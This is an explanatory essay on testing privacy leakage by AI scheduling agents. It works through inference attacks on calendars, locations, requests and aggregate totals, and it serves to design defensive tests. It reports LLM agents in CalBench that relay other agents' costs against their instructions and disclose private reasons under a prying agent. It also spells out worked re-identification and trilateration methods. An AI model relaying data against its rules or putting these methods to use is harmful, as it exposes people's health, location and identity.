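Suppose instead that Dana's agent picks two of her free half-days at random each week and offers only those. The weekly score falls to 1. The agent never offers Tuesday or Friday morning, but each week it also leaves out six of the eight ordinary half-days. It offers each ordinary half-day one week in four on average, so after five weeks about 1.9 of the eight have yet to come up. After twelve weeks the average is 0.25, and the gap in the offers points to the same two mornings as the full grid did. Limiting the offers therefore only delays the inference. To hide the gap, the agent could offer only Wednesdays and Thursdays.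 A missing Tuesday would then mean nothing, but the agent would have fewer times to choose from.

Under the third design, the client's agent proposes times and Dana's agent answers yes or no. A cooperative client stops at the first yes. If Dana is free about a third of the time, that takes two or three proposals, which gives a score of 1 to 1.5. But Dana's test allows the attacker 20 requests a week and her week has only ten half-days, so an active client can learn her availability for the whole week. Two questions a week, about Tuesday and Friday mornings, are enough to confirm a suspicion. This design protects her from a curious client only if something also limits the number of questions.

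How much an agent reveals also depends on how it refuses a meeting. Wallace, Freuder and Minca, in *Possibilistic reasoning and privacy/efficiency tradeoffs in multi-agent systems*, compared plain acceptances and rejections with replies that list the meetings in conflict. Listing conflicts reveals calendar entries that the other agent never asked about. Agents can still deduce a good deal when replies are plain, because they propose only times that fit their own schedules. *Constraint-based reasoning and privacy/efficiency tradeoffs in multi-agent problem solving* describes agents that keep a partial model of each other's calendars and use it to deduce information that no message contained. These deductions can speed up agreement as well as undermine privacy, so a designer can't simply prohibit them.

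With one suspicious counterpart, Dana is better off if her own agent proposes the slots, because it then decides which ones come up. In a group, the proposer loses more privacy than the others. Farhadi and Jennings point out that the initiator sends its offers to everybody, while each responder replies only to the initiator, so with five responders the initiator loses five times as much per slot as a responder does. CalBench shows a smaller gap with language models. The agent that spoke first in a meeting lost 4.71 units of VPS on average, against 3.78 for those who spoke later, with no significant difference in scheduling cost to offset the loss.

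Farhadi and Jennings simulated negotiations with 100 possible outcomes and five to ten agents, and found that larger offers led to agreement in fewer rounds but leaked more information. When the initiator could choose how many time slots to offer in each round, up to a cap, raising the cap from two to no limit increased the peak average leakage by about 18%. Requiring at least 25 slots per round, instead of at least one, increased it by 57%. It seems sensible to give the agent a maximum and no minimum.

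Limiting the grid to the coming week doesn't help much against a client that schedules something every week, since that client eventually sees all twelve weeks. It does help if contact is rare, because a client that sees only three of the twelve weeks will find on average 1.7 ordinary half-days that look as fixed as the treatment.

Sharing availability far ahead makes recurring appointments easier to spot, because they are already in the calendar and most others aren't. Suppose ordinary half-days are only 10% full ten weeks out. The chance that a given one is busy in two such weeks is 1%, and the client would need nine near weeks to get it that low. Two distant weeks therefore distinguish Dana's treatment from the rest of her calendar about as well as nine near ones. An agent that has to share dates that far ahead would do better to offer only two or three.

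### Handing the calendars to one scheduler

People who built scheduling agents in the early 2000s often assumed that negotiation protects privacy better than a central scheduler, because nobody has to give up a whole calendar. Maheswaran and colleagues tested this with three agents and two meetings, one for all three and one for two of them. Each agent could lose one unit of privacy to each of the other two, so the group had six units to lose. With a central scheduler, two agents gave their full preferences to the third and lost one unit each, so the group lost a third of the total.

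In the first of the two distributed methods, agents start by exchanging constraints with everybody they share a meeting with. They lost four of the six units through that exchange alone. In the second, agents search for a schedule in a chain and pass running totals up and down it. An agent that knows when the meetings are can subtract its own part from these seemingly harmless totals and narrow down the others' preferences. The loss was between 45% and 90% by most of the six measures.

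*Analysis of Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Greenstadt, Pearce and Tambe, 2006) went on to examine how design decisions, including what messages contain and whether agents have to wait for one another, affect privacy as well as efficiency. *Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Reasoning* (Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues, 2006), the longer version of the VPS work, concludes that distribution protects privacy only if agents are also unsure what the others know about the constraints linking them.

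A negotiation made of small, individually harmless messages can leak more than handing over a calendar once, but I would not take this as advice to send Dana's calendar to a central scheduler. The calculation counts a leak to any agent equally, and with only two parties the central agent could be the client's. That objection would not apply to a scheduler run by somebody with no interest in the contract. Cryptographic methods can also find a common time without a central scheduler, though more slowly.

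### Language-model agents in CalBench

The older simulations used agents that follow a fixed procedure, whereas CalBench uses language models. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 slots. They schedule five meetings one after another, each involving three of the agents. Many slots contain errands, which an agent can move for a penalty, and some contain commitments that it can't move. The entries have private reasons, such as an intake session at an eating disorder clinic. An agent can read its own reasons but never needs to share them. After exchanging messages, each participant writes the meeting into its own calendar, and the meeting counts only if all three have chosen the same slot.

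In the first set of experiments, seven models each played 72 tasks in teams of copies of the same model, producing 504 games and 36,858 direct messages. The models' VPS was about 1.0 to 1.6, equivalent to learning two or three slots for certain. A script in which agents send all their costs to the initiator scored 4.25. The most private script scored about 0.47 but had very high scheduling costs. In a later run with 90 tasks, a script that offered at most two slots at a time scheduled fewer than half of its meetings, while full cost sharing scheduled all of them.

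The models therefore leaked far less than full disclosure but two to three times as much as the most private script. Leaking more helped them only a little. When some errands cost more to move than others, games with higher VPS had slightly lower excess costs (costs above those of the best possible schedule). There was no significant relation when all errands cost the same to move.

The later run put different models in the same team and changed the measure. After each meeting, every agent reported how its beliefs about the other calendars had changed. Only movement toward the truth counted, and the score left out a fixed allowance of five slots for the communication that scheduling requires. These scores are not comparable with the earlier 1.0 to 1.6. For the games with varied costs, Zou and colleagues report:

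| Model | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Excess VPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 15.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 12.85 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79% | 0.53 | 8.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.36 | 8.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 0.59 | 7.21 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 4.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 3.49 |

The two models that leaked most also scheduled the most meetings, about seven points more than the two that leaked least. GPT-5.4 Mini kept its leakage score low partly by rarely mentioning its own costs and constraints, which appeared in 6% of its messages against 29% for the other models. Its teams therefore had less information for deciding whose errand to move, and it had the highest excess cost and the least fair division of the burden. Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less and had the lowest excess cost, so low leakage doesn't always make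 schedules worse. A separate model that read the messages found more leakage overall than the agents had reported, and Zou and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

### Other people's free slots

In the first set of games, agents passed on a third party's availability in 18.9% of messages. For example, one agent wrote that "Agent 2 mentioned being free at slot 3". The count comes from a search for messages that contain another agent's number close to a word about availability, so it may include some questions. Agents also relayed other agents' costs or errands in 1,757 messages, although their instructions forbade them to share costs, or to share details of errands with agents outside the meeting.

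Dana's sharing rule applies only to her own agent. If her agent tells a supplier's agent when she is free, the supplier's agent can tell the client's. Relaying free slots is usually helpful because it saves a round of questions, but the client can also obtain Omar's calendar this way without contacting him. A test limited to messages from Dana's agent to the client would miss both cases. The tester should include every message about Dana that reaches the client, whoever sends it, and the rule should specify whether recipients may pass her availability on.

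### What a prying agent got

Another 216 games included an agent instructed to pry. It drew out 22 messages that CalBench counts as semantic leaks, meaning they contained words from the private reasons. All 22 came from two Gemini models. One agent offered to move an errand "to keep things simple and avoid sharing private calendar details", but in the same sentence it said the errand was preparation for a bankruptcy filing. After the agents had agreed on a meeting time, another agent mentioned a legal settlement and a discussion with a rabbi about conversion.

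The true number is probably a little below 22. The count includes one refusal because it contains the words "private meeting". Two other messages name the meeting that the agents were arranging, but its participants could apparently already see that name. All three are among the 12 messages, out of the 22, that involve a reason the benchmark rates as sensitive.

The rate of about one leak in ten games may understate the risk, because the prying agent used a fixed strategy, and attackers that planned their questions did much better in the audits by Das and colleagues. These leaks were also all direct disclosures, not inferences.

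In CalBench's first experiments, the parser that measured shared availability recognized only slot numbers and a fixed set of phrases. It would miss "Tuesday afternoon", so it undercounted what a careful reader could learn. More importantly for Dana, the availability score resets to 0.5 at every meeting and treats each slot separately. The 16 slots have no weekdays and never repeat, so an attacker can't find a weekly pattern and compare it with a clinic timetable.

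### Testing for the reason

CalBench and the earlier scheduling research measure how much of the calendar a counterpart learns, but not how often it can infer the reason for a block from free and busy times alone. They also don't compare different limits on how far ahead an agent shares its availability, so the tester has to build that experiment for Dana's rule.

The test needs simulated calendars that repeat from week to week, with standing meetings, holidays and cancellations. If the tester fills the calendars at random, as CalBench does, Dana's two mornings will stand out far more than they would in an office where everybody has a Monday meeting. The attacker should also get the timetables in the specification.

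The choice of control determines which secret the test measures. If the tester deletes the treatment and leaves the mornings open, the attacker only has to notice that somebody is away on fixed mornings, which it may do almost perfectly without knowing why. A second control should keep the same mornings blocked but replace the treatment with a course or another client, with its own holidays and cancellations. Any success above the baseline on this comparison must come from inferring the reason for the absences.

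With the second control, the two calendars are identical until a date on which the timetables differ, such as a clinic closure or a university vacation. A twelve-week test with no such date would find no leakage, even though the same rule could fail in the thirteenth week. The tester should include at least one such date in every run and let the attacker ask about it.

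## Testing shared places, travel plans and requests

Free slots show when Dana is away, and the places her agent mentions can show where she has gone. Her rule permits sharing travel needs, so her agent may name a convenient station, say how soon she can reach a site, or ask for a quiet hotel room. Unlike Muse, which gave a keyboard buyer its user's address, Dana's agent never sends her exact location. But a counterpart can often work it out from vaguer answers.

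### Finding a place from three distances

"5 km away" fits every point on a circle, so it looks much safer than an address. Suppose an attacker can claim to stand anywhere and ask how far away a person is. It claims to stand at (0,0), then at (6,0), then at (0,8), with coordinates in kilometers, and the answer is 5 km each time. If the person is at (x, y), then:

x² + y² = 25

(x − 6)² + y² = 25

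x² + (y − 8)² = 25

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 12x = 36, so x = 3. Subtracting the third from the first gives 16y = 64, so y = 4. The attacker has located the person at (3,4) without travelling.

Rounding the answers makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it. If the service rounds to the nearest kilometer, "5 km" means anything from 4.5 to 5.5 km, and the three answers only place the person in a patch about 1.6 km wide and 1.2 km high. But the attacker can claim to move. At (0,0) the answer is 5 km, while at (−1,0) the true distance is 5.66 km and the answer becomes 6 km. Somewhere between those points the answer changes, and there the distance is exactly 5.5 km. Halving the gap seven times finds that point to within 8 meters. Doing the same from the other two positions gives the attacker three almost exact distances to use in the same equations as before.

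With rounding, the attacker needs 27 requests instead of three. Dana's test allows 20 requests a week, so the attacker would finish in the second week, provided the target is a fixed place, such as a home or a clinic.

Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues, in *Swipe Left for Identity Theft*, tried these attacks on 15 popular dating apps in January 2023, using profiles they had set up. Six apps let them find a user's exact or nearly exact location. Grindr gave precise distances and happn gave rounded ones. The other four, Badoo, Bumble, Hinge and Hily, had a search filter that revealed whether a user was within a chosen distance, such as 5 km. Hinge and Hily never displayed distances.

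Ranking people by distance can reveal how far away someone is, even when the distances are hidden. Grindr users could hide their distance, but the app still sorted people by it. *Protecting K-Nearest Neighbor Queries from Location Inference Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker that changes its claimed position and notes where the target swaps places with another user in the ranking. At that point, both are equally far from the claimed position, so an attacker that knows the other user's location also knows the distance to the target. Dana's agent would reveal this kind of information if it answered "Omar is closer" whenever the client asked which engineer could come.

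Tinder and LOVOO resisted the attack because they changed each user's position before calculating anything. They divide the map into cells, a mile wide on Tinder and a kilometer wide on LOVOO, and treat everyone in a cell as being at the same point. An attacker can find that point but nothing more precise, even with unlimited queries. If an app instead calculates from the exact position and rounds only the answer, an attacker can recover the exact position with enough queries.

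Partial fixes have had mixed results. Bukhteyev (2024), in *The Illusion of Privacy*, located users of the dating app Hornet to within 10 meters even when they had turned off the distance display. After the developers changed the app, accuracy fell to 50 meters, according to Check Point's *Not So Private After All*, but that is still precise enough to identify a hospital.

### Travel times instead of distances

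Dana's agent answers questions about travel, though it is unlikely to state distances. Suppose her treatment ends at noon on Tuesday, and the client's agent asks for the earliest time she could reach each of three sites. The time between noon and each arrival is the travel time to that site, and the client can use a public route planner to turn the three travel times into a rough starting area. If the client doesn't know when she is free to leave, it can work that out too by asking about a fourth site, much as a satellite receiver uses an extra satellite to correct its clock.

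Traffic makes these estimates crude, but the client rarely needs coordinates because it already has a short list of explanations from the calendar, and the places on it may be far apart. If the clinic is ten minutes from the client's depot and the university is forty, the client can ask for a 12:15 meeting at the depot, and if the agent accepts, that one ordinary question has all but ruled out the university.

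A designer can copy the dating apps' solution by calculating every arrival time from the same fixed place, such as Dana's office. The agent would also have to add enough time for her to arrive from wherever she really is. It could do this by always allowing her an hour to reach anywhere in town, though this would waste some hours.

An attacker that treats the Monday night flight as independent evidence that Dana is ill will give it too much weight. Her agent asked for the flight because she has to be home on Tuesday morning, and the client already knew she was busy then. The flight does show that she has to be in town for the Tuesday commitment, which makes it less likely that the commitment is a regular video call with another client.

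### Home, work and four known points

Repeated places reveal more than single ones. In *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, Krumm (2007) collected at least two weeks of GPS data from each of 172 drivers. His best method estimated each driver's home as the median of the last places they reached before 3 a.m. each night. The estimate was within about 60 meters of the home for at least half of the drivers. He then looked up the coordinates in a free online phone directory and got the right name for about 5% of drivers. This rate was low in large part because the directory listed only a third of the drivers at their own addresses.

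Krumm also tested how much he had to blur the data before he could no longer find any home address. He had to round every point to a grid with 5 km spacing or add random noise of about the same size.

Adding the workplace makes a person much easier to single out. Golle and Partridge, in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, used census data on 103 million American workers to count how many people share the same pair of home and work areas. At the level of a census block, often a single city block, the median was one person. For census tracts, which have about 1,500 working residents, it was 21, and for counties it was 34,980. Golle and Partridge estimate that blurring a trace by about a kilometer still reveals the tract. The cells that protect a dating app user's exact position would therefore not hide someone whose approximate home and workplace are both known. (The census data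 were synthetic, generated from real records to protect the workers, but three separately generated versions gave nearly the same results.)

AI agents have made the last step, from places to a name, cheap. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, simulated three weeks of phone locations around the real homes and workplaces of 43 Swiss volunteers. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the two places, checked the type of building in a federal register, and searched directories, company pages and social media for a matching resident. They named 18 of the 43 people (42%) correctly and one wrongly. Each search took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, while a skilled analyst would once have needed hours. Comparing the 42% with Krumm's 5% exaggerates the progress, because Krumm used real drives and looked only for the home, while the simulated traces had clear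 clusters at both places.

All of these attacks start with an unnamed trace and try to find out whose it is. Dana's client can do the reverse, because it already knows her name and wants to learn where else she goes. It can buy unnamed traces from companies that trade in phone data, and it knows where Dana was on several occasions because its own agent arranged the visits. If only one trace passes through all those places at the right times, it is hers, and the rest of it shows where she goes on Tuesday mornings. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) reports that US regulators took action in 2024 against one such company, Gravy Analytics, whose data on about a billion devices included visits to medical offices.

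In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with locations recorded hourly and only as precisely as the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the locations and times less precise helped little, since uniqueness fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution. Data ten times as coarse would reduce uniqueness by only about a fifth.

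Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimate that four known points would single out 93% of people in a data set of 60 million. They extrapolated this from data on a million people, and the lower bound they could prove is 22%, rising to 87% with a fifth point. Critics had argued that people look unique only because such data sets are small, and one estimated that four points would single out 1% of people in a set of about 20 million. The paper tested that critic's method on data where the answer was known. Using a sample of 200,000 people and two known points, the method gave a prediction that 30% of a million people would be unique, but the real figure was about 70%.

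These studies picked the known points at random from each person's trace. Meetings at the client's headquarters would be less distinctive, because Dana's colleagues and many others were there too. A hotel in one city and a site visit in another would rule out more people. Location matching belongs in Dana's test only if her client could plausibly buy location data, and the specification should say under "side knowledge" whether it could.

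### Language models as guessers

A counterpart can use shared places to identify the clinic, and it can also guess at an illness from what the agent asks for. Researchers showed in 2013 that Facebook likes predict private traits, but they needed a statistical model trained for the purpose. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that general language models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from short pieces of public text. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and they worked at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators and 240 times as fast.

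Radway and colleagues used an app to read the calendar, contacts, current location and ten photos on the phones of 465 participants. Two open models from Meta used this data to produce five guesses about each person. Participants rated 48.8% of the guesses accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. About one guess in nine concerned a medical or mental health condition. Some participants confirmed very specific guesses, such as attention deficit disorder and the drug they took for it.

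The study gives no baseline for its accuracy figure, and one of the app's guesses, "a homeowner with a moderate to high income" in a suburb, is true of a great many people. A third of the errors were wrong assumptions about income, such as a model assuming that someone in a rich neighborhood was rich. The app could also read calendar titles, including one containing the word "Ultrasound", which a free-or-busy block would have hidden. The study therefore measures what Dana's own agent could infer from her phone. Her client receives far less information, but the agent may act on what it infers, and its requests can then reveal the conclusion.

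### What a helpful request gives away

Huang and colleagues tested this with InferPriv, published in October 2026. They invented ten people, each with 27 harmless memories covering background, tastes and daily activities. They then added three records pointing to one of ten sensitive attributes: type 1 diabetes, hypertension, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome, gout, Judaism, Islam, financial distress or low income. The agent answered one of ten routine messages, such as a question about hotel needs or a dinner order. There were 950 instances after they excluded implausible combinations, such as pregnancy for men.

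In one case, a coordinator asks Paula, who has diabetes, whether she can attend a conference and needs anything from the hotel. Her agent mentions a Friday meeting and her vegetarian diet. It doesn't mention diabetes, but it asks for "A refrigerator suitable for storing insulin". Other replies ask for an aisle seat for a pregnant woman, or for a return before sundown on Friday for a Jewish traveler.

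A separate model, GPT-5.6-Luna, played a passive recipient. It read only the reply and made at most three guesses about the sender's private attributes. Huang and colleagues collected five replies per case and counted a leak if any of the five led to a correct guess. As a control, they repeated the test with the three sensitive records removed and subtracted that leak rate from the original one. In Paula's control run, every guess was about her vegetarian diet.

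They ran everything twice, once with a plain instruction to personalize the reply and once with an added warning not to overshare. "Direct" below means that a reply contained the attribute's name or a synonym, and "inferred" means that one of the three guesses was right, after subtraction:

| Model | Direct, no warning | Inferred, no warning | Direct, with warning | Inferred, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
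| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the warning, the first three models almost never named the attribute, yet the recipient still identified it in 16.2% to 25.2% of cases, or 13.0% to 21.0% when allowed only one guess. A test that searched the messages for forbidden words would have passed all three models. The warning did little harm to the replies, which still met the users' stated requirements in 90% to 96% of cases.

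Longer reasoning didn't reduce inference much either. Without the warning, raising GPT-6.1-Sol's reasoning effort from low to high cut direct disclosure from 18.1% to 4.9%, but it cut inference only from 45.8% to 39.8%. With the warning, the inference rate was 29.4% at low effort, 25.2% at medium and 28.6% at high.

Another experiment removed the attribute's name from the memory. For example, a tax record that had listed type 1 diabetes, insulin and glucose monitoring now listed only the supplies. With the warning on, this did not reduce the recipient's success rate, which was 25.3%, compared with 25.2% before. The rate was lower, at 17.8%, when the memory said only that the person has diabetes. Huang and colleagues suggest that details give the model more chances to be helpful. An agent that has read about insulin supplies, for instance, may well consider the need for a fridge.

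### How much weight the figures can bear

A single reply leaks less often than these figures suggest, because a case counts as a leak if any of its five replies leaks. For GPT-6.1-Sol with the warning, the rate per reply could be anywhere from about 5%, if each leaking case leaked in only one reply, to about 25%, if each leaked in all five. The worst of five is still a reasonable measure for a principal who makes similar trips to the same client.

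The users were synthetic, and a tenth of each memory concerned the secret. Real memories are larger and messier, which could make the secret less prominent or give the agent more details to act on. The result also depends on one guessing model that knew nothing about the sender, while a coordinator who knew the sender personally would have more information to start with.

InferPriv defines direct disclosure narrowly, which favors the agents. It counts "insulin" and "keep kosher" as cues for inference because neither is on its list of names and synonyms. Many people would call both direct disclosure, and a slightly longer word list could catch them. Some of the 16% to 25% is therefore easier to prevent than true inference from harmless items.

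Huang and colleagues counted leaks only where the task didn't require the agent to mention the need, which applied to 98 of the 100 attribute-task pairs. But they judged this from explicit constraints in the memory. Paula's records don't explicitly list a need for a fridge, so the benchmark treats the fridge as unnecessary, even though she might need it to store a week's insulin.

InferPriv's recipient also never asks anything, and a passive test alone would make Dana's rule look safer than it is. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, built an attacker that sends a series of ordinary requests. It might ask for a restaurant without mentioning diet and notice that the agent avoids places that serve a lot of meat. It then repeats the request, asks the agent to arrange catering, and keeps the guess "vegetarian" only if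 the new choice fits. Across four benchmarks, its score for recovering hidden facts was more than six times that of the best rival attack. Giving the rivals the same number of requests did not close the gap. Defenses that checked each response separately still leaked a substantial amount of information, while stronger controls that kept track of earlier requests reduced both the leakage and the agent's usefulness.

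Besides sharing information with the client, an agent sends requests to hotel sites, maps and booking services. A search for hotels within walking distance of a hospital may reveal more than any message to a colleague. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) extends the same kind of test to the records that these services keep of an agent's calls.

### Asking for the need without its reason

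Huang and colleagues propose that the agent ask whether the room has a refrigerator and leave out the medication. They didn't test this, but a calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how well it could work. Say one traveler in 200 has type 1 diabetes. Half of those travelers ask for a fridge, and so do 4% of everyone else, for baby food, leftovers or other medicines. Then:

P(diabetes | fridge) = (0.5 × 0.005) / (0.5 × 0.005 + 0.04 × 0.995) ≈ 0.059

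The request for a fridge raises the probability from 0.5% to 5.9%. If the agent adds "for medication", and only 0.5% of the other travelers would say that, the probability is 33%. If it adds "for insulin", the probability is close to 100%. Leaving out the reason keeps the probability much lower because other people want a fridge for different reasons.

Each further request reduces that cover. If Paula's agent also asks for a low-sugar breakfast, as 40% of diabetics and 3% of others might, the probability that she has diabetes rises back to 46%, even though neither request gives a reason.

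Running InferPriv again with bare requests would not be enough to show whether they leak private information. A guesser that reads a request for a fridge may name diabetes because it is the best-known reason to ask for one, and the benchmark would count that as a leak. Its control wouldn't correct for this, because the control users have no reason to ask for a fridge. As with Dana's blocked mornings, the test needs a second control, in which people want the same thing for other reasons. It also has to count the fridge as something the user needs. Otherwise, an agent that silently drops the request will score well on both privacy and usefulness.

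Sometimes the agent can avoid sending the message by checking the hotel's website or asking the hotel directly, so that the coordinator at work never sees the question. Huang and colleagues also suggest that the agent explain the risk and get the user's approval before it sends a revealing request. Asking for approval seems workable for a rare request, such as one about a hotel fridge, but not for every message.

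Some requests reveal almost as much as the reason behind them. Hardly anybody asks for a halal meal without a religious motive, although a vegetarian meal may serve instead if the traveler doesn't mind going without meat. "Back before sundown on Friday" can become "home by 3:30 on Friday", which many parents and commuters might ask for, but this hides the reason only once. In London the sun sets shortly before 4 p.m. in December and after 9 p.m. in June, so a client that arranges trips all year would see the deadline move with the sunset. The agent could ask for 3 p.m. in every season, but its principal would then lose several hours of work every Friday in summer.

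## Testing totals and summaries

Dana's rule also lets her agent share team totals, such as weekly hours. Two totals that differ by one person reveal that person's figure, even if neither total includes any names. If ten employees earn 52,000 on average and nine of them average 50,000, the ten earn 520,000 together and the nine earn 450,000, so the tenth earns 70,000.

Rounding helps a little. If the employer rounds both averages to the nearest thousand, the tenth salary could be anything from 60,500 to 79,500, because multiplying the averages back into totals magnifies the rounding errors. But a tenth employee who earned 200,000 would still stand out.

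The two totals can come from different sources. Suppose Dana's agent reports 204 hours for the team, and the client knows from its own site bookings that the other five members account for 180. Dana must account for the remaining 24. If the total drops to 190 the next week and the bookings stay the same, Dana's hours have fallen by 14.

### Minimum group sizes and trackers

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that refusing to give totals for small groups almost never keeps individuals' data secret. In its example, a database of 12 people at an invented university gives no total that covers fewer than two people or more than ten. It needs the upper limit because anyone who knew the total for all 12 could subtract the total for 11 to get the remaining person's value.

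Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the database blocks a query for the total salary of female computer science professors. But it returns the total salary of the five women, $90,000, and of the four who aren't computer science professors, $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

A questioner doesn't need to find a new pair of groups for each victim. The seven men can serve for everybody. The questioner asks for the total salary of everyone who is either male or Dodd, which is $119,000, and then of everyone who is either female or Dodd, which is $90,000. Together these two totals count Dodd twice and everybody else once. The men earn $104,000 and the women $90,000, so all 12 earn $194,000. In thousands:

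119 + 90 − 194 = 15

Denning and colleagues call a group like "male" a general tracker. Any group works if it includes at least twice the minimum number of records and leaves out at least that many. A database that refuses every group smaller than a quarter of its records can therefore still have a tracker, and a similar attack with two groups works for minimums up to a third. Trackers are also easy to find. If the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups qualify, so a questioner can guess one.

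In a team of six, even a very strict rule fails. Suppose Dana's agent gives totals only for groups of exactly three. The client picks three of her colleagues, A, B and C, and asks four questions:

Dana = [(Dana + A + B) + (Dana + A + C) + (Dana + B + C) − 2 × (A + B + C)] / 3

The first three totals count Dana three times and each colleague twice, and the fourth removes the colleagues.

Denning and colleagues mention one fix that divides people into fixed blocks and gives totals only for whole blocks. Dana would always report on the same six people. The client could no longer compare overlapping groups, but it could still subtract its own site bookings. The block also changes whenever somebody joins or leaves the team, and comparing the totals before and after can reveal that person's hours.

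### Recovering everyone's secret from noisy totals

If exact totals are dangerous, the agent could add small errors to them. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors would have to be. In their model, each of n people has one secret bit, such as 1 if the person is in treatment and 0 otherwise. The attacker knows everything else about each person, uses those details to specify a group, and asks how many people in the group have a 1. Each answer may be off by up to E people.

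*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains two attacks on this model. In the slow one, the attacker asks about every possible group, then guesses any list of n bits that fits all the answers to within E. The guess is wrong about at most 4E people.

To see why, suppose the guess were wrong about more than 4E people. It would give some of them a 0 instead of a 1, and the others a 1 instead of a 0. One of these two groups must contain more than 2E people. The attacker asked about every set of people, including that group, and the group's total in the guess differs from its true total by more than 2E. But both totals are within E of the answer, so they can't differ by more than 2E. The guess is therefore wrong about at most 4E people, so if answers are off by up to 5% of n, the attacker recovers at least 80% of the secrets.

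Asking about every group takes 2ⁿ questions, which is too many for a large database. In the fast attack, the attacker asks about random groups instead, and the number of questions only has to grow in proportion to n. If a guess is wrong about m people, a random group contains roughly half of them. Some of these errors make the guess's total too high and others make it too low, typically leaving a difference of about √m. If E is well below √m, a random question has a fair chance of ruling the guess out, and enough questions will rule out all such bad guesses. The remaining guesses are therefore wrong about at most some multiple of E² people.

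This gives Dinur and Nissim's threshold, which is that the attacker recovers nearly all the secrets if the noise is well below √n. With 10,000 people, √n is 100, and if answers were off by up to 5, the attacker would be wrong about on the order of 25 people. The attacker can find a suitable guess quickly with linear programming, a standard method for solving many inequalities at once. This works even if a quarter of the answers are badly wrong.

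These attacks also work in practice. Some of the same researchers reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to answer such questions safely. The US Census Bureau carried out a larger reconstruction on its own data in 2018, which led it to change how it protected the 2020 census.

Noise above the threshold doesn't make the totals private. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a database that discards a random half of its records and answers from the rest. Nobody can recover 75% of the secrets, because half are gone, but the database may reveal everything about the people whose records remain.

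Dana's team has only 63 possible groups, so a client with 20 requests a week could ask about all of them by the fourth week. If the answers may be off by one person, the slow attack guarantees only that the client is wrong about at most four of the six people, which is useless. But an error of one is also large for a count that runs from zero to six.

### Deciding whether someone is in the total

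Reconstruction requires the attacker to choose many groups. Membership inference can work with figures about a single group, provided there are enough of them. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, wanted to help forensic scientists find out whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample left by many people. They used about 500,000 positions in the genome where people commonly differ. At each position, a person has zero, one or two copies of a given variant, which can be written as a frequency of 0, 0.5 or 1. The test compares this with the variant's frequency in the mixture and in a reference population:

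D = |person − reference| − |person − mixture|

D is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the population. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 30% in the population, and somebody with two copies is one of 100 people in a mixture. On average, this person's presence raises the frequency in the mixture to 30.7%. But the random choice of the other 99 people moves it by about three percentage points either way, so the attacker learns almost nothing from one position. Over many positions, the small shifts add up in proportion to the number of positions, while the random part grows only as the square root of that number, so using 100 times as many positions makes the signal ten times as clear.

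Homer and colleagues mixed DNA from 41 or 47 people, in some cases adding DNA from 184 others. They identified every member of these mixtures with no false positives, even when each person supplied only 0.15% to 0.25% of the DNA. The attacker needs the target's genetic data, or a parent's, and a reference population of similar ancestry. At the time, many medical researchers published variant frequencies for their patients, believing that averages hid individuals. Anyone who can place a person in the patient group learns that the person has the disease.

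Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, applied the idea to crowds. They took the 10,000 most active travel cards in London in March 2010 and counted how many of a group's members used each of 582 stations in each hour. The attacker had to tell groups that included a target from groups that didn't, using a classifier trained on its side knowledge. The score is the chance that the attack ranks a random group with the target above a random group without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The averages over 150 targets depended heavily on what the attacker knew:

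| Side knowledge | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 | Groups of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements of 1,100 travelers, including the target, in the same week | 0.83 | Near 0.5 | Not tested |
| Earlier counts for the same groups, and which ones included the target | Above 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Earlier counts for other groups, and which ones included the target | 0.78 | Near 0.5 | Slightly above 0.5 |

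The classifier scored 0.99 for groups of 9,500, but it had been trained on the same 150 groups, labeled with the right answers. It may have learned to recognize each group by its commuting habits, without detecting the target's own trips. An attacker in regular contact with one organization could do the same.

People with regular habits were easier to find. In groups of 1,000, the score was 0.97 for a Monday and 0.80 for a Saturday. San Francisco taxis, which go wherever their passengers want, were much harder to detect than commuters. Dana's treatment is as regular as a commute, which may make her easier to find too.

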